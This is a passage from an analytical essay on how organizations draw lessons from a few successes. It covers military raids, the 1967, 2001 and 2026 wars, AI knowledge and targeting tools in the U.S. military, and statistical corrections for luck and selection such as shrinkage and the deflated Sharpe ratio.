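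The missions may still have done some good. The United States lost the war, but nobody can observe how it would have gone with fewer raids, or tell from a single defeat which part of the strategy was at fault. Schroden's argument is strongest as a criticism of using the number of completed missions as a measure. That number would have been much the same whether or not the campaign was working, so it was almost no evidence either way.

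### Strikes whose results nobody publishes

For some recent operations, the public record omits even the immediate result. Loucks (2026), in *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes*, compares American air strikes with the aid programmes he helped oversee at the State Department from 2018 to 2025. His office spent about $80 million a year on some 20 projects in East Africa. Before each project began, staff recorded the starting conditions and agreed on how to measure success.

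US strikes have become harder to assess. In January 2024, US Africa Command announced that a strike in Somalia had killed six members of the militant group al-Shabaab and harmed no civilians. By March 2025, it was announcing little more than that a strike had killed enemy combatants. Loucks writes that two regional commands have stopped producing the information needed to judge whom a strike hit and how many people it killed or injured. Congress has required a yearly report on civilian casualties since fiscal year 2018, but the Defense Department has failed to meet this requirement for three years in a row.

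Classified records may contain more, so the armed forces could still be learning from the strikes, but people outside the Pentagon can't check what the forces learn. Rules for measuring results don't guarantee good measurement. A 2020 inspection found that Loucks' own bureau was not meeting the department's standards, and that one employee was responsible for overseeing 86 projects worth almost $147 million.

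Loucks' account of what the aid achieved shows how useful a basic record can be. He counted 10 major attacks in Mogadishu in 2015, 18 in 2016 and 42 in 2017, when a single truck bomb killed 587 people. Donors then paid for stronger checkpoints around the city. When al-Shabaab attempted another truck bombing in December 2019, the bomb went off at a checkpoint on the edge of the city. No attack since then has come close to the scale of the 2017 bombing.

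The yearly counts alone are weak evidence, because some improvement was likely after such a terrible year. The place where the second truck exploded is better evidence, because it shows directly that a checkpoint kept the bomb out of the centre. Loucks helped run these programmes, so he has a stake in their success, but he also reports that they never contained al-Shabaab outside the city, where it may now be stronger than before.

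### When AI reads the records

Language models can help with GAO's complaint that busy staff couldn't find the right lesson. CALL already has a tool called Quick-Fire. According to *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024), it searches observations, doctrine and other documents, answers questions in ordinary language and links its answers to its sources. It can also draft summaries and after-action reports. Planned additions would find patterns in the data and recommend solutions.

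A larger system, VICTOR, is meant to give every soldier similar help on a phone. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) announced in August that a first group of soldiers and civilians had begun testing it. Users get one synthesized answer instead of a list of documents. Paul Reese, who directs the Army office guiding these changes, said the Army had identified more than 1,600 databases to load into VICTOR, including after-action reviews, professional papers and doctrine. AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) reported that the Army intended to begin releasing the tool in October, but it is unclear whether it did.

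The benefits could be large. A squad leader who would never have searched JLLIS may learn within seconds that other units had the same trouble with a vehicle. Advice on technical problems like this is usually easy to test, and units will discover a wrong answer after a few attempts. Advice about raids is harder to check, so the form of the answer matters more.

#### What a single answer can hide

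Suppose a soldier asks which gate to use and VICTOR recommends the back one. The answer could be based on 200 raids or on one. Someone may have disagreed at the time, as the scout and the driver did about the night raid, but a summary of only the majority view will omit their objection. The raids may also come from a war against a different enemy.

Loading many databases adds a risk of counting one raid several times. A unit's report might lead to a CALL bulletin, an officer's article and a paragraph in a manual. All four documents would recommend the back gate. Links to the sources help a reader who opens them, but four links look like four pieces of evidence. The answer should therefore give the number of separate raids, their dates and the main objection, as a rule in a shared file should.

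Reese also expects VICTOR to flag when much of the force isn't following doctrine, which could prompt the Army to change it. Such alerts could expose a bad rule that no one had dared to question. But a practice can spread because it is easy, or because one admired unit had luck with it, so its popularity doesn't show that it works. The Army would still need to compare the results of units that follow the doctrine with those of units that don't.

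The Army's announcement presents shared lessons as an alternative to "trial and error". That makes sense for mistakes that others have already made and understood. But where the best method is still uncertain, trials are the only source of new evidence. If every unit follows the same advice from its phone, the Army will collect many results for the recommended method and none for the alternatives.

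#### AI in doctrine writing and the human checks

The writers of Army manuals have also begun using AI, though mostly for small tasks. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reports that it helps them with grammar, readability and first ideas. In one case, a model wrote three paragraphs and the manual's writer kept one sentence. The directorate that produces the manuals is training all its staff in basic use and at least one person in each division as an expert. Its director, Richard Creed, said that people "will review every line" a model produces.

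Another of its tools searches hundreds of texts for historical episodes that illustrate a point of doctrine, a task that could once take days. This is useful for teaching, but with so many texts to search, a writer can find a victory to illustrate almost any rule, including a false one. An episode found this way is evidence for the rule only if the writer also looks for cases in which the same approach failed.

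Human review does catch errors. Stenson gives an example in which an AI tool wrote a test question from an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test noticed because they were an expert on the subject. A squad leader usually asks VICTOR a question because he isn't an expert, so he is less likely to notice such a mistake. Reese said that people will also decide what VICTOR's findings should change.

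An expert who checks every line can confirm that a sentence matches its source and that the source is current. If the source is a sincere report that using the back gate worked, the sentence will pass this check. To catch the false lesson, the reviewer would have to find out how many units had tried the front gate, and the database may not include that number.

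## Military lessons drawn from a few successes

Counting attempts is hardest for whole wars, because a country fights few of them and rarely faces the same kind of enemy twice. People applied lessons from quick victories in 1967, 2001 and January 2026 to harder fights. The winners were skilled in all three cases, but other causes could also explain the results.

### Israel's tanks in 1967 and 1973

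On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Israeli tanks crossed the Sinai desert to the Suez Canal in four days, and Israel also defeated Jordan and Syria within the week. Many Israeli commanders concluded that fast-moving tanks with air support could break through almost any defence. Over the next six years the army concentrated on tanks and neglected the infantry and artillery that would normally fight beside them.

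A more balanced army would probably have won too. Egyptian troops had little air cover after the first morning, and on the second day their high command ordered a hasty retreat that became a rout. If either kind of Israeli army had a 95% chance of winning in those conditions, the victory is not evidence that one was better than the other (0.95 / 0.95 = 1). Israel's air superiority helped on all three fronts, so they were not independent tests. At Abu Ageila, one of the hardest battles, infantry cleared the trenches at night while paratroopers attacked the Egyptian guns and tanks broke through, so Israel's own experience included a good argument for using all its forces together.

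On 6 October 1973, Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with many portable anti-tank weapons, while surface-to-air missiles kept most Israeli aircraft away. Israeli tanks rushed toward the infantry in small groups, mostly without infantry or artillery support of their own. The division defending the canal lost more than half of its roughly 280 tanks in about a day, and a larger counterattack failed on 8 October.

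The doctrine was only part of the cause. Israeli intelligence had thought an attack unlikely, so most reservists were still at home and only a few hundred soldiers held the forts along the canal. Relying on tanks worked much better on the Golan Heights, where Syria attacked the same day and an outnumbered Israeli tank brigade held the northern sector for four days.

Some foreign observers then drew the opposite lesson, that missiles had made the tank obsolete. But on 14 October, Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the cover of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, and more than 200 tanks were lost in a day. Israeli forces, which had begun to combine tanks with infantry and artillery again, started crossing the canal the next night. An observer who considered only the fighting up to 8 October would have reached a very different conclusion from one who included the following week.

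### The Afghan model

American air strikes on Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001. A few hundred US special forces soldiers and CIA officers joined anti-Taliban Afghan militias and directed precision bombs at Taliban positions. Kabul fell on 13 November and Kandahar, the Taliban's last major stronghold, in early December. Supporters of this "Afghan model" concluded that the United States could overthrow other governments with air power, commandos and local allies instead of a large army.

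The political scientist Stephen Biddle questioned this in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (2002) by comparing battles in the war. In the early battles, many Taliban fighters stood in exposed positions, and bombs killed them from a distance. Better-trained al-Qaeda fighters soon learned to spread out, dig in and hide. Before Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American surveillance found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions that troops eventually identified there. Enough defenders usually survived the bombing that ground forces had to attack them. Biddle concluded that the model works when the local allies are roughly as skilled and motivated as the enemy. At Tora Bora in December 2001, the Afghan allies had little enthusiasm for the fight, and Osama bin Laden escaped.

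Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith replied in *Winning with Allies* (2005) that precision bombing lets much weaker allies win. If an enemy gathers its troops to stop a militia, it gives the bombers a target, but if it scatters them to survive the bombing, they may be too spread out to stop even lightly armed fighters. They pointed to northern Iraq in 2003, where Kurdish fighters and US special forces defeated larger Iraqi units. But many of the Iraqi soldiers had little training or will to fight, so Biddle's theory also predicts that result.

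Only a battle between weak allies and skilled, determined defenders would distinguish the two theories. If the allies had a 30% chance of winning such a battle under Biddle's theory and a 70% chance under his opponents' theory, one victory would favour the opponents' theory by only 2.3 to 1.

The 2011 war in Libya partly tested the Afghan model. NATO aircraft began attacking the government's forces in March, but poorly trained rebels advanced and retreated for months, and Tripoli did not fall until August. By then, foreign advisers had helped some of the rebels fight better. Supporters of the model can cite the victory, but the long stalemate and the advisers' help fit Biddle's argument. The original lesson was true in some conditions, but its supporters stated it too broadly.

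### The Caracas raid and the war on Iran

On 3 January 2026, US special forces flew into Caracas by helicopter and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. No American died, but the Associated Press reported that seven service members were wounded. *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation* (Garcia Cano, Madhani and Janetsky, 2026) gave an early count of Venezuelan losses. Venezuela's defence ministry put the total killed at 83, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and largely complied with American demands.

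Eight weeks later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Reason's *There Was No Delcy Rodríguez in Iran* reports that a few days into the war, President Trump called the Venezuelan operation "the perfect scenario". He also said he would help choose Iran's next leader, as he had "with Delcy in Venezuela". An official described the new approach as "decapitate and delegate", meaning the United States would remove a leader and then work through a successor.

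#### Did the raid shape the decision?

John Feeley, a former US ambassador to Panama and former Marine helicopter pilot, attributed Trump's decision to intervene in Iran largely to his "unbelievable good luck" in Caracas. Phillips interviewed him for the Guardian article *Trump 'Reaping Bitter Fruit' of Thinking Iran Intervention as Easy as Venezuela*. Thomas Shannon, a former ambassador to Brazil, agreed and believed Trump had expected killing Iran's leaders to have the same effect as the Caracas raid. Both men spoke after the war had gone badly, so hindsight may have made the connection seem clearer to them than it was.

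Four weeks before the war, Elliott Abrams, who was Trump's special representative for Iran in his first term, told the Washington Examiner (*Threats, military buildups, and negotiating offers*, 2026) that the raid and the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites had both been complete military successes. He wondered whether the president would "over-learn a lesson" and forget that not every operation goes perfectly. Two days earlier, *Trump turns to Venezuela playbook on Iran, but differences sharp* (Tandon and Dunlop, 2026) had listed important differences between the two cases. Tehran is far inland, power in Iran is more widely spread, and an American helicopter mission to free hostages there in 1980 had ended in disaster. These warnings were not made in hindsight, but they don't show what Trump himself was thinking.

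The most detailed account is a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). It reports that the raid "especially emboldened" Trump, but also describes other causes. Iran had responded weakly to the June 2025 bombing, which strengthened his impression that a war would be quick. Israeli prime minister Binyamin Netanyahu presented an attack as almost certain to succeed. In late February, intelligence that Khamenei would meet other top officials above ground, in daylight, made the attack more urgent.

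Some of these causes were at work before the raid. Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues report in *All the President's men* that Netanyahu had asked Trump in December to approve Israeli strikes on Iran's missile sites. Reason adds that the Biden administration had also considered attacking Iran, which had been surprisingly passive through a series of setbacks since 2023. If Trump had a 60% chance of going to war without the raid and an 80% chance after it, the war would be only weak evidence that the raid had influenced him, because that influence would have made war only about 1.3 times as likely (0.8 / 0.6).

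Iran's restraint may itself have led to superstitious learning. Iran had held back when its government was not fighting for survival, which was weak evidence of how it would respond when it was. Trump's confidence also seems to have come from a longer run of successes. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew things would be all right, he answered, "Because it always is." According to The Irish Times, his advisers had also seen him take large risks and succeed, and they deferred to his instincts.

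A reviewer can judge this decision without relying on its result, because reporters have described much of the advice Trump received. *Ahead of strikes, Trump was told Iran attack is high risk* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that briefers described both high risks and large potential rewards. American intelligence officials thought the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's military, but they considered a popular uprising and a new secular government unrealistic. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. Trump assumed that Iran's government would give in before doing so. That assumption was the weakest part of his reasoning, and it would have been just as weak if Iran had surrendered.

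#### Skill and luck in Caracas

The raid's success owed much to skill. US forces had practised on a replica of the building, as Fortune reported, and had help from a source inside Maduro's circle. In *The Maduro Raid*, a commentary written three days later, CDR Salamander insists that it was "not by luck" that Venezuela shot down no American helicopters.

But the raid was a close call. Lopez (2026), in *Two American heroes awarded Medal of Honor during State of the Union*, recounts how bullets hit Eric Slover, the pilot of the lead Chinook helicopter, four times as he prepared to land. He turned the aircraft so that its gunners could fire back, landed it and handed control to his copilot, who was also wounded. Trump said the mission's success had depended on Slover. His flying took great skill, but he could not control where the bullets hit him. An organization that counts the raid only as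 a success overlooks how easily it could have failed.

Nobody has published the odds that planners gave the mission. If their preparation had raised its chance of success from 50% to 80%, the mission would still have failed one time in five. Success would be only 1.6 times as likely at 80% as at 50%, so a single success is weak evidence for the higher figure. Even proof of the raiders' skill would be little help in predicting whether Iran's government would surrender, since that depended on what Iranian officials stood to lose.

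#### What the war showed

Iran's government survived, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba replaced him. Fighting declined under a ceasefire in April, but some strikes resumed within weeks. Chatham House's *Trump asked questions of Iran when he did not know the answers* (2026) describes a June memorandum between the United States and Iran as a relief for Trump, whose patience the conflict had tested. In August, Iran was still demanding control of the Strait of Hormuz and payment for war damage, according to a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026).

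Feeley and Shannon think the Venezuelan method failed in Iran because Iran's institutions are stronger. Reason argues that the United States never really tried it there. In Caracas, American forces removed one man and left his government in place. In Iran, they attacked the whole state, threatened everyone in uniform and killed some of the officials they had hoped would take over. Rodríguez had something to gain by cooperating, while Iran's surviving leaders had good reason to resist.

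These explanations lead to different lessons. If Feeley and Shannon are right, planners should avoid the method against any well-entrenched government. If Reason is right, it might work even there, if a successor survived and had an acceptable deal to take. The war cannot show which explanation is right, because Iran differed from Venezuela in both respects. American officials were already considering military action against Cuba, according to Reason, and Feeley feared that they would repeat the mistake.

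### The lesson about Russian air defences

People also drew conclusions from the raid about Venezuela's Russian-made anti-aircraft missiles. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth joked that they "didn't quite work so well". An article from West Point's Modern War Institute warned against extrapolating from the raid to other missions, but concluded that Moscow should worry about how badly its equipment had performed.

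Analysts soon offered other explanations. In Breaking Defense's *After US raid on Venezuela, analysts weigh lessons about Russian air defenses*, Ralph Savelsberg, a missile defence specialist, pointed out that the roughly 150 American aircraft vastly outnumbered the defences. He added that US forces would have known where to strike if Venezuela had not moved its launchers. Mark Cancian, another analyst, noted that Russian systems had been reasonably effective in Ukraine against a less sophisticated opponent. Army Technology emphasized American jamming and missiles that home in on radar.

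A New York Times investigation, republished by the Deccan Herald, then reported that the main systems had not been connected to radar. Some parts were in storage, and Venezuela had long lacked the spare parts and expertise to maintain the equipment. But Slover's medal citation, as quoted by HeliOps, refers to a flight through "hostile Integrated Air Defense Systems", so the public accounts don't fully agree.

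If the missiles were disconnected, we can't learn from the raid how well they work when switched on. American aircraft would have got through whether a working battery could stop 5% of attackers or 50%. The raid is still a useful warning to a country that is considering buying such weapons but might struggle to maintain them.

The war on Iran did not settle the matter either. By mid-May, Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft and damaged an F-35A, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). But Iran uses its own air defences as well as Russian ones, so analysts would need to know which weapon hit each aircraft, and how often each type had fired and missed, before they could judge the Russian systems.

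### Claude and Maven in the two operations

Little is known about what AI contributed to the raid. On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Anthropic's model Claude, supplied through a partnership with the data company Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), and Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on specific operations (*AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro*). Claude might have summarized documents or helped to plan the attack. Unless we know which, nobody can tell whether the raid would have gone differently without Claude, so the raid's success is not evidence that the model is good at planning raids.

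Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for handling intelligence and choosing targets. It helped staff generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign included 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

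These numbers show that the staff worked fast. Like the count of completed night raids in Afghanistan, they don't show whether the strikes hit the right targets or brought the war closer to an end. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working around the clock would have about 14 minutes per target, although staff may have checked many of the targets before the war.

#### The strike on the school in Minab

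One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

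The suggested causes could all have contributed. Old intelligence could have led to the same strike without any AI, but software that presents an old entry as a current target can make people less likely to question it. The pace may have left too little time for anyone to act on a warning. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September congressional hearing said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

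If the records of this strike survive, investigators could learn how the error happened by checking when someone last verified the target, what Maven displayed, who saw a warning and how long the reviewer spent on the decision. They could not learn from one strike whether AI makes such errors more common. For that, they would have to check a random sample of strikes planned with and without the software, including those that caused no public outcry. Nobody has published a count of such errors across the 13,000 strikes, so the one known disaster does not give an error rate.

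### The AI tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

On 12 May, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that a small team had used AI to automate the delivery of top-secret intelligence to aircrews (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). People had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get a report to a crew at a lower level of classification, and the new tool did it in two or three seconds. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft over the last 60 days", but he gave no figures.

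Faster warnings could plausibly save aircraft. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, flies at about 200 miles an hour, so it can cover 65 to 100 miles while people process a warning. A report of a missile launcher on its route could easily arrive too late. But a faster warning saves an aircraft only if the enemy would otherwise have hit it and the crew can still steer it away.

The losses were heavy even with the tool. The table shows how many Reapers the United States had lost in the war, according to news reports.

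| Date of report | Reapers lost so far | Average losses per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 11 | 1.1 |
| 9 April | 24 | 0.4 |
| 13 August | At least 45 | About 0.2 |

The decline after 9 March is weak evidence for Conley's claim. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that the tool had been in use since the first day of the war, which would leave no earlier period to compare. The transcript is less clear. Conley said that the team recognized the danger on the first day, but the 60 days he mentioned would have begun about two weeks later, in mid-March. He may have been rounding. Even if the tool started in mid-March, American strikes may have destroyed some of Iran's defences by then, and crews may have learned which areas to avoid. The April ceasefire probably explains much of the later decline.

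The totals also include aircraft that the tool had little chance of saving. Some Reapers crashed after their operators lost contact with them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* reports that others were on the ground when Iran struck their bases. Commanders could also protect crewed aircraft by sending Reapers into dangerous areas instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* credits the drones with helping to keep crewed fighters from being shot down over hostile territory.

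Conley's command could support its claim by comparing similar flights with and without the tool. If it introduced the tool squadron by squadron, in an order unrelated to the danger each faced, analysts could compare losses per flight hour in the same areas and weeks. The order matters because if the crews facing the greatest danger got the tool first, they might lose more aircraft than the others even if the tool worked well.

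The comparison would also need many flights. If the tool cut the chance of losing an aircraft from 1% per flight to 0.5%, analysts would need about 4,700 flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer flights, they could more easily miss a real benefit or see one that isn't there.

A quicker check would use the time of each warning to find cases in which an aircraft was due to enter a missile's range less than 20 minutes after someone detected the launcher, too soon for a warning sent the old way to help. Analysts would still have to estimate the chance of a hit. If 100 crews turned away and each would have faced a 2% risk, the tool saved about two aircraft, although the command might have recorded 100 successful warnings.

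Seck's article also gives a small example of how a report can change as people pass it on. In the official transcript, Conley mentions sending intelligence to "an MQ-9 crew", but in the article "nine crew members" use AI to process it. Someone who read only the article could misunderstand who operates the tool.

### Lessons that hold up

People who write about military learning often choose victories whose lessons later failed. The lessons of 1967, 2001 and January 2026 all did, at least in part. Such cases can show how an error happens but not how often it does. If 100 short wars each produced one lesson and 80 of the lessons held up, a historian could write a book about only the other 20. Readers might conclude that armed forces should ignore their victories, even though most of the lessons were right. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would have to list the lessons that armies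 drew from a set of wars before looking at what happened next.

The 1967 war showed that aircraft parked in the open are easy targets, and that lesson has held up well. Egypt built concrete shelters afterwards, and Israel destroyed few Egyptian aircraft on the ground in 1973. Shelters had limits, since American-led forces broke through Iraqi ones with precision bombs in 1991. But the lesson still applied in 2026, when an Iranian attack damaged five American refuelling aircraft on the ground at a base in Saudi Arabia. The Congressional Research Service also lists an E-3 radar plane damaged at the same base, reportedly while parked on an unprotected taxiway.

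The lesson about sheltering aircraft depended much less on luck or the enemy's morale than the lesson about tanks. Anyone who examined a burnt-out aircraft in 1967 could see what had destroyed it and that a concrete roof might have helped. But to learn how much the tanks had contributed to the victory, Israel's commanders would have needed to know how a different army would have done against the same retreating enemy.

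## Correcting estimates for luck and selection

An organization with only three results of its own can still estimate how well a method works if it knows how similar methods have done. Statisticians can also correct for luck when someone has picked the best result out of many, and can use more information from each episode than whether it succeeded. Most of these techniques depend on records of failed attempts, which organizations often don't keep.

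### Pulling a short record toward the average

The army unit that succeeded in three raids out of three has a perfect record, but nobody should expect it to succeed every time. If similar methods work 60% of the time on average, a sensible estimate for the back gate lies somewhere between 60% and 100%. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate from few observations toward the average of similar cases:

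estimate = group average + w × (own record − group average)

w = T / (T + S/n)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the unit's own record counts. T is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true success rates, so it measures how much similar methods really differ. S is the variance of a single outcome, which measures how much luck affects one raid, and n is the number of raids.

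Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so that T is 0.1², or 0.01. For a raid with a 60% chance of success, S is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Then

w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.24/3) = 0.01 / 0.09 ≈ 0.11

estimate = 0.60 + 0.11 × (1.00 − 0.60) ≈ 0.64

Three perfect raids raise the estimate by only four points. The weight also equals n / (n + S/T). Here S/T is 24, so the group average counts as much as 24 of the unit's own raids.

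The table shows the estimate after an unbroken run of successes, depending on how much similar methods differ.

| Successes in a row | Standard deviation of 5 points (T = 0.0025) | 10 points (T = 0.01) | 20 points (T = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 64% | 73% |
| 10 | 64% | 72% | 85% |
| 30 | 70% | 82% | 93% |

Shrinkage can also change which method looks best. A second unit that succeeded in 40 of 50 raids (80%) has a worse record than the first but a higher estimate, about 74%, because its longer record gets more weight. The formula assumes n counts independent results. For a business unit whose ten contracts all depend on one client, n should be 1.

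Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, demonstrated the gain with baseball. They used 18 players' batting averages (the share of a player's official turns at bat that end in a hit) after their first 45 turns in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. According to *Stein's Paradox*, a summary of the experiment, using each player's early average as the prediction gave a total squared error of 0.077. Shrinking every average most of the way toward the group's reduced that error to 0.022, an improvement by a factor of 3.5.

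The paper also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis infection and worked through a computer simulation. Efron and Morris reported that shrinkage cut the mean squared error by more than half in all three examples. They built on Charles Stein's proof from the 1950s that shrinking the estimates lowers the expected total error when someone estimates at least three quantities at once. The guarantee covers only the total, so some individual estimates may get worse.

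### Where the average and the spread come from

The group average and T come from a reference class, the set of similar past cases an analyst uses for comparison. Suppose the army has records of 20 methods, each tried ten times, with an average success rate of 60%. If the methods were all equally good, luck alone would give their recorded rates a variance of about 0.24/10, or 0.024. If the actual variance is 0.034, the remaining 0.01 estimates T. If it is 0.024 or less, the records contain no sign that the methods differ, and the best estimate for each is the average.

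Twenty methods are too few to estimate T precisely. In this example, T could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.03, which would put the estimate for the back gate between 60% and 71%, still well below 100%.

Analysts usually do all this with a multilevel model, which estimates the group average, each method's success rate and T together. The estimates for methods with few trials move furthest toward the average. The model can have further levels, such as raids within units and units within divisions, and can include the conditions of each raid. In the earlier example of 200 raids, 91% succeeded against weakly guarded compounds and 58% against strongly guarded ones. A model that included the strength of the guard would pull the estimate for a new method used on weakly guarded compounds toward 91% instead of the overall 75%.

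Judgments of people need the same adjustment. In *The performance of football club managers*, Bell, Brooks and Markham (2013) adjusted English managers' results for the characteristics of their teams, since a manager with expensive players should win more often. They then used simulation to find what range of points luck could have produced.

An organization that runs AI agents can build reference classes easily, because software can log every run. A memory file could then list a tool's record of three successes in three runs, the 60% success rate of similar tools, and an estimated success rate of 64% for this tool.

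### Allowing for the choice of a winner

Picking the best of many records, as headquarters did with its 20 units, needs its own correction. Suppose a company's agent completes 60% of one kind of task. Engineers write 20 new versions of its instructions and try each on the same 50 tasks, and the best version completes 37, or 74%. A version no better than the old one would complete 37 or more only 2.8% of the time. But if none of the 20 were better and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would complete 37 or more is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43%.

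That figure is too high if the versions resemble one another. If all 20 succeeded and failed on exactly the same tasks, they would amount to a single attempt, and 2.8% would be right. The economist Halbert White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) describes a test that allows for such overlap. Applied to the agents, it works roughly like this:

1. Make a table of every version's result on every task, including the versions that did badly.
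2. Draw 50 tasks at random from the table, allowing repeats, and find each version's success rate on them.
3. Subtract the version's real success rate on the original 50 tasks. The difference comes only from which tasks happened to turn up.
4. Keep the largest difference among the 20 versions, and repeat the draw thousands of times.

The winner beat the old version by 14 points. If the largest difference reaches 14 points in, say, 30% of the draws, luck could easily explain the win. Each draw uses the same tasks for every version, so the scores of similar versions rise and fall together, and the test doesn't treat those versions as separate attempts. White designed the test for forecasting and trading rules, so his version resamples stretches of time instead of tasks.

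David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014) needs less information. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Bailey and López de Prado first work out how high a ratio the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

hurdle ≈ σ × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.72N))]

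Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. In their example, an analyst tries 100 independent strategies, the ratios have a variance of 0.5 (so σ is about 0.71), and the best strategy has a yearly ratio of 2.5 over five years. The hurdle is 0.71 × 2.53, or about 1.8. After adjusting for the length of the record and occasional large losses, they are 90% confident that the strategy's true ratio beats the hurdle, short of the usual 95%. If the analyst had tried only this strategy, the hurdle would have been zero and the confidence above 99.99%.

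White's test requires the full results of every failed attempt. The deflated Sharpe ratio requires only the number of independent attempts and how widely their results varied, but it is easy to get wrong or manipulate. If the analyst in the example reported ten attempts instead of 100, the confidence would rise from 90% to 99.4%.

If the engineers had deleted the other 19 versions, nobody could run either correction, but a reviewer could still calculate how many attempts would make the winner's score unremarkable. With about 25 independent attempts, there would be an even chance that at least one worthless version completed 37 tasks or more, so the reviewer would need to find out whether the engineers might have tried that many.

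Both corrections test whether the winner did better than luck alone would explain. To estimate how good it is, the engineers can shrink its result toward the average of all 20 versions. If that average was 60% and the versions' true success rates had a standard deviation of five points, the winner's result on its 50 tasks would get a weight of 0.34, and its estimated success rate would be about 65%. The company should expect a gain of about five points, instead of the 14 it saw.

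### Getting more from each episode

In the shrinkage formula, reducing S has the same effect as collecting more trials. Suppose experts could score each raid from its log, and their scores were right on average and had a quarter of the variance of a plain success or failure. S would fall from 0.24 to 0.06, and the weight on three raids would rise from 0.11 to 0.33, the same weight as twelve raids recorded only as successes or failures.

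Football analysts have such a measure, called expected goals. They give each shot a probability of becoming a goal, based on thousands of earlier shots (van Ours, 2026, *Dust in the Wind*). The probability depends on the distance and angle to the goal, the part of the body used, and the type of pass and attack. A team's expected goals for a match are the sum of these probabilities. Each shot in effect has its own reference class, so the measure uses information from far more matches than the team has played.

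Van Ours converts expected goals into expected points by treating each team's goals as random draws from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. For example, a team might create chances worth 1.5 goals, allow chances worth 1.0 and lose 1–0. With those chances, it would win about 49% of the time and draw 26% of the time. A win is worth three points and a draw one, so the team's expected points were about 1.7 (3 × 0.49 + 0.26), although it earned none.

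Brechot and Flepp (2020), in *Dealing With Randomness in Match Outcomes*, recommend using expected goals alongside recent results. Van Ours reports that they found recent expected goals predict later results better than recent goals do.

The advantage of expected goals over actual goals is mostly short-term. According to Soccermatics' *History and application of xG*, the difference in noise between the two measures is small after about 16 matches, and actual goals then deserve more attention. Expected goals describe what an average player would do with each chance, so a team with excellent strikers will keep scoring more than the model predicts. More matches reduce the noise in the results but don't remove this error from the model. An organization that scores its raids or mergers this way would face the same problem, so it should keep checking the scores against eventual results.

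### Coaches dismissed after bad luck and after bad play

In *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, Flepp and Franck (2021) used expected goals to separate coaches who lost because their teams played badly from those who lost because of bad luck. They studied five seasons in Europe's five top leagues. They called a dismissal wise if the team had played badly and unwise if it had mostly been unlucky, then compared each group with teams that had a similar run of poor play or bad luck but kept their coach.

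Teams improved more after wise dismissals than comparable teams that kept their coach, but did no better than comparable teams after unwise ones. Combining the two kinds of dismissal would therefore understate the benefit of replacing a coach whose team was playing badly. A board that kept its coach may have known something about him that isn't in the match data, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized experiment. But it accounts for regression to the mean, because the teams that kept their coach had had equally bad runs to those that replaced him.

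*Performance expectations of professional sport teams and in-season head coach dismissals* (Rocaboy and Pavlik, 2019) found a similar pattern in England and France with a different method, and concluded that dismissing a coach may help only if the team had been underperforming. *Causes and Consequences of Multiple Dismissals* (Narita, Tena and Buraimo, 2022) studied 114 first dismissals of a season and 36 second ones in Italy, and found a limited improvement after the first and none after the second.

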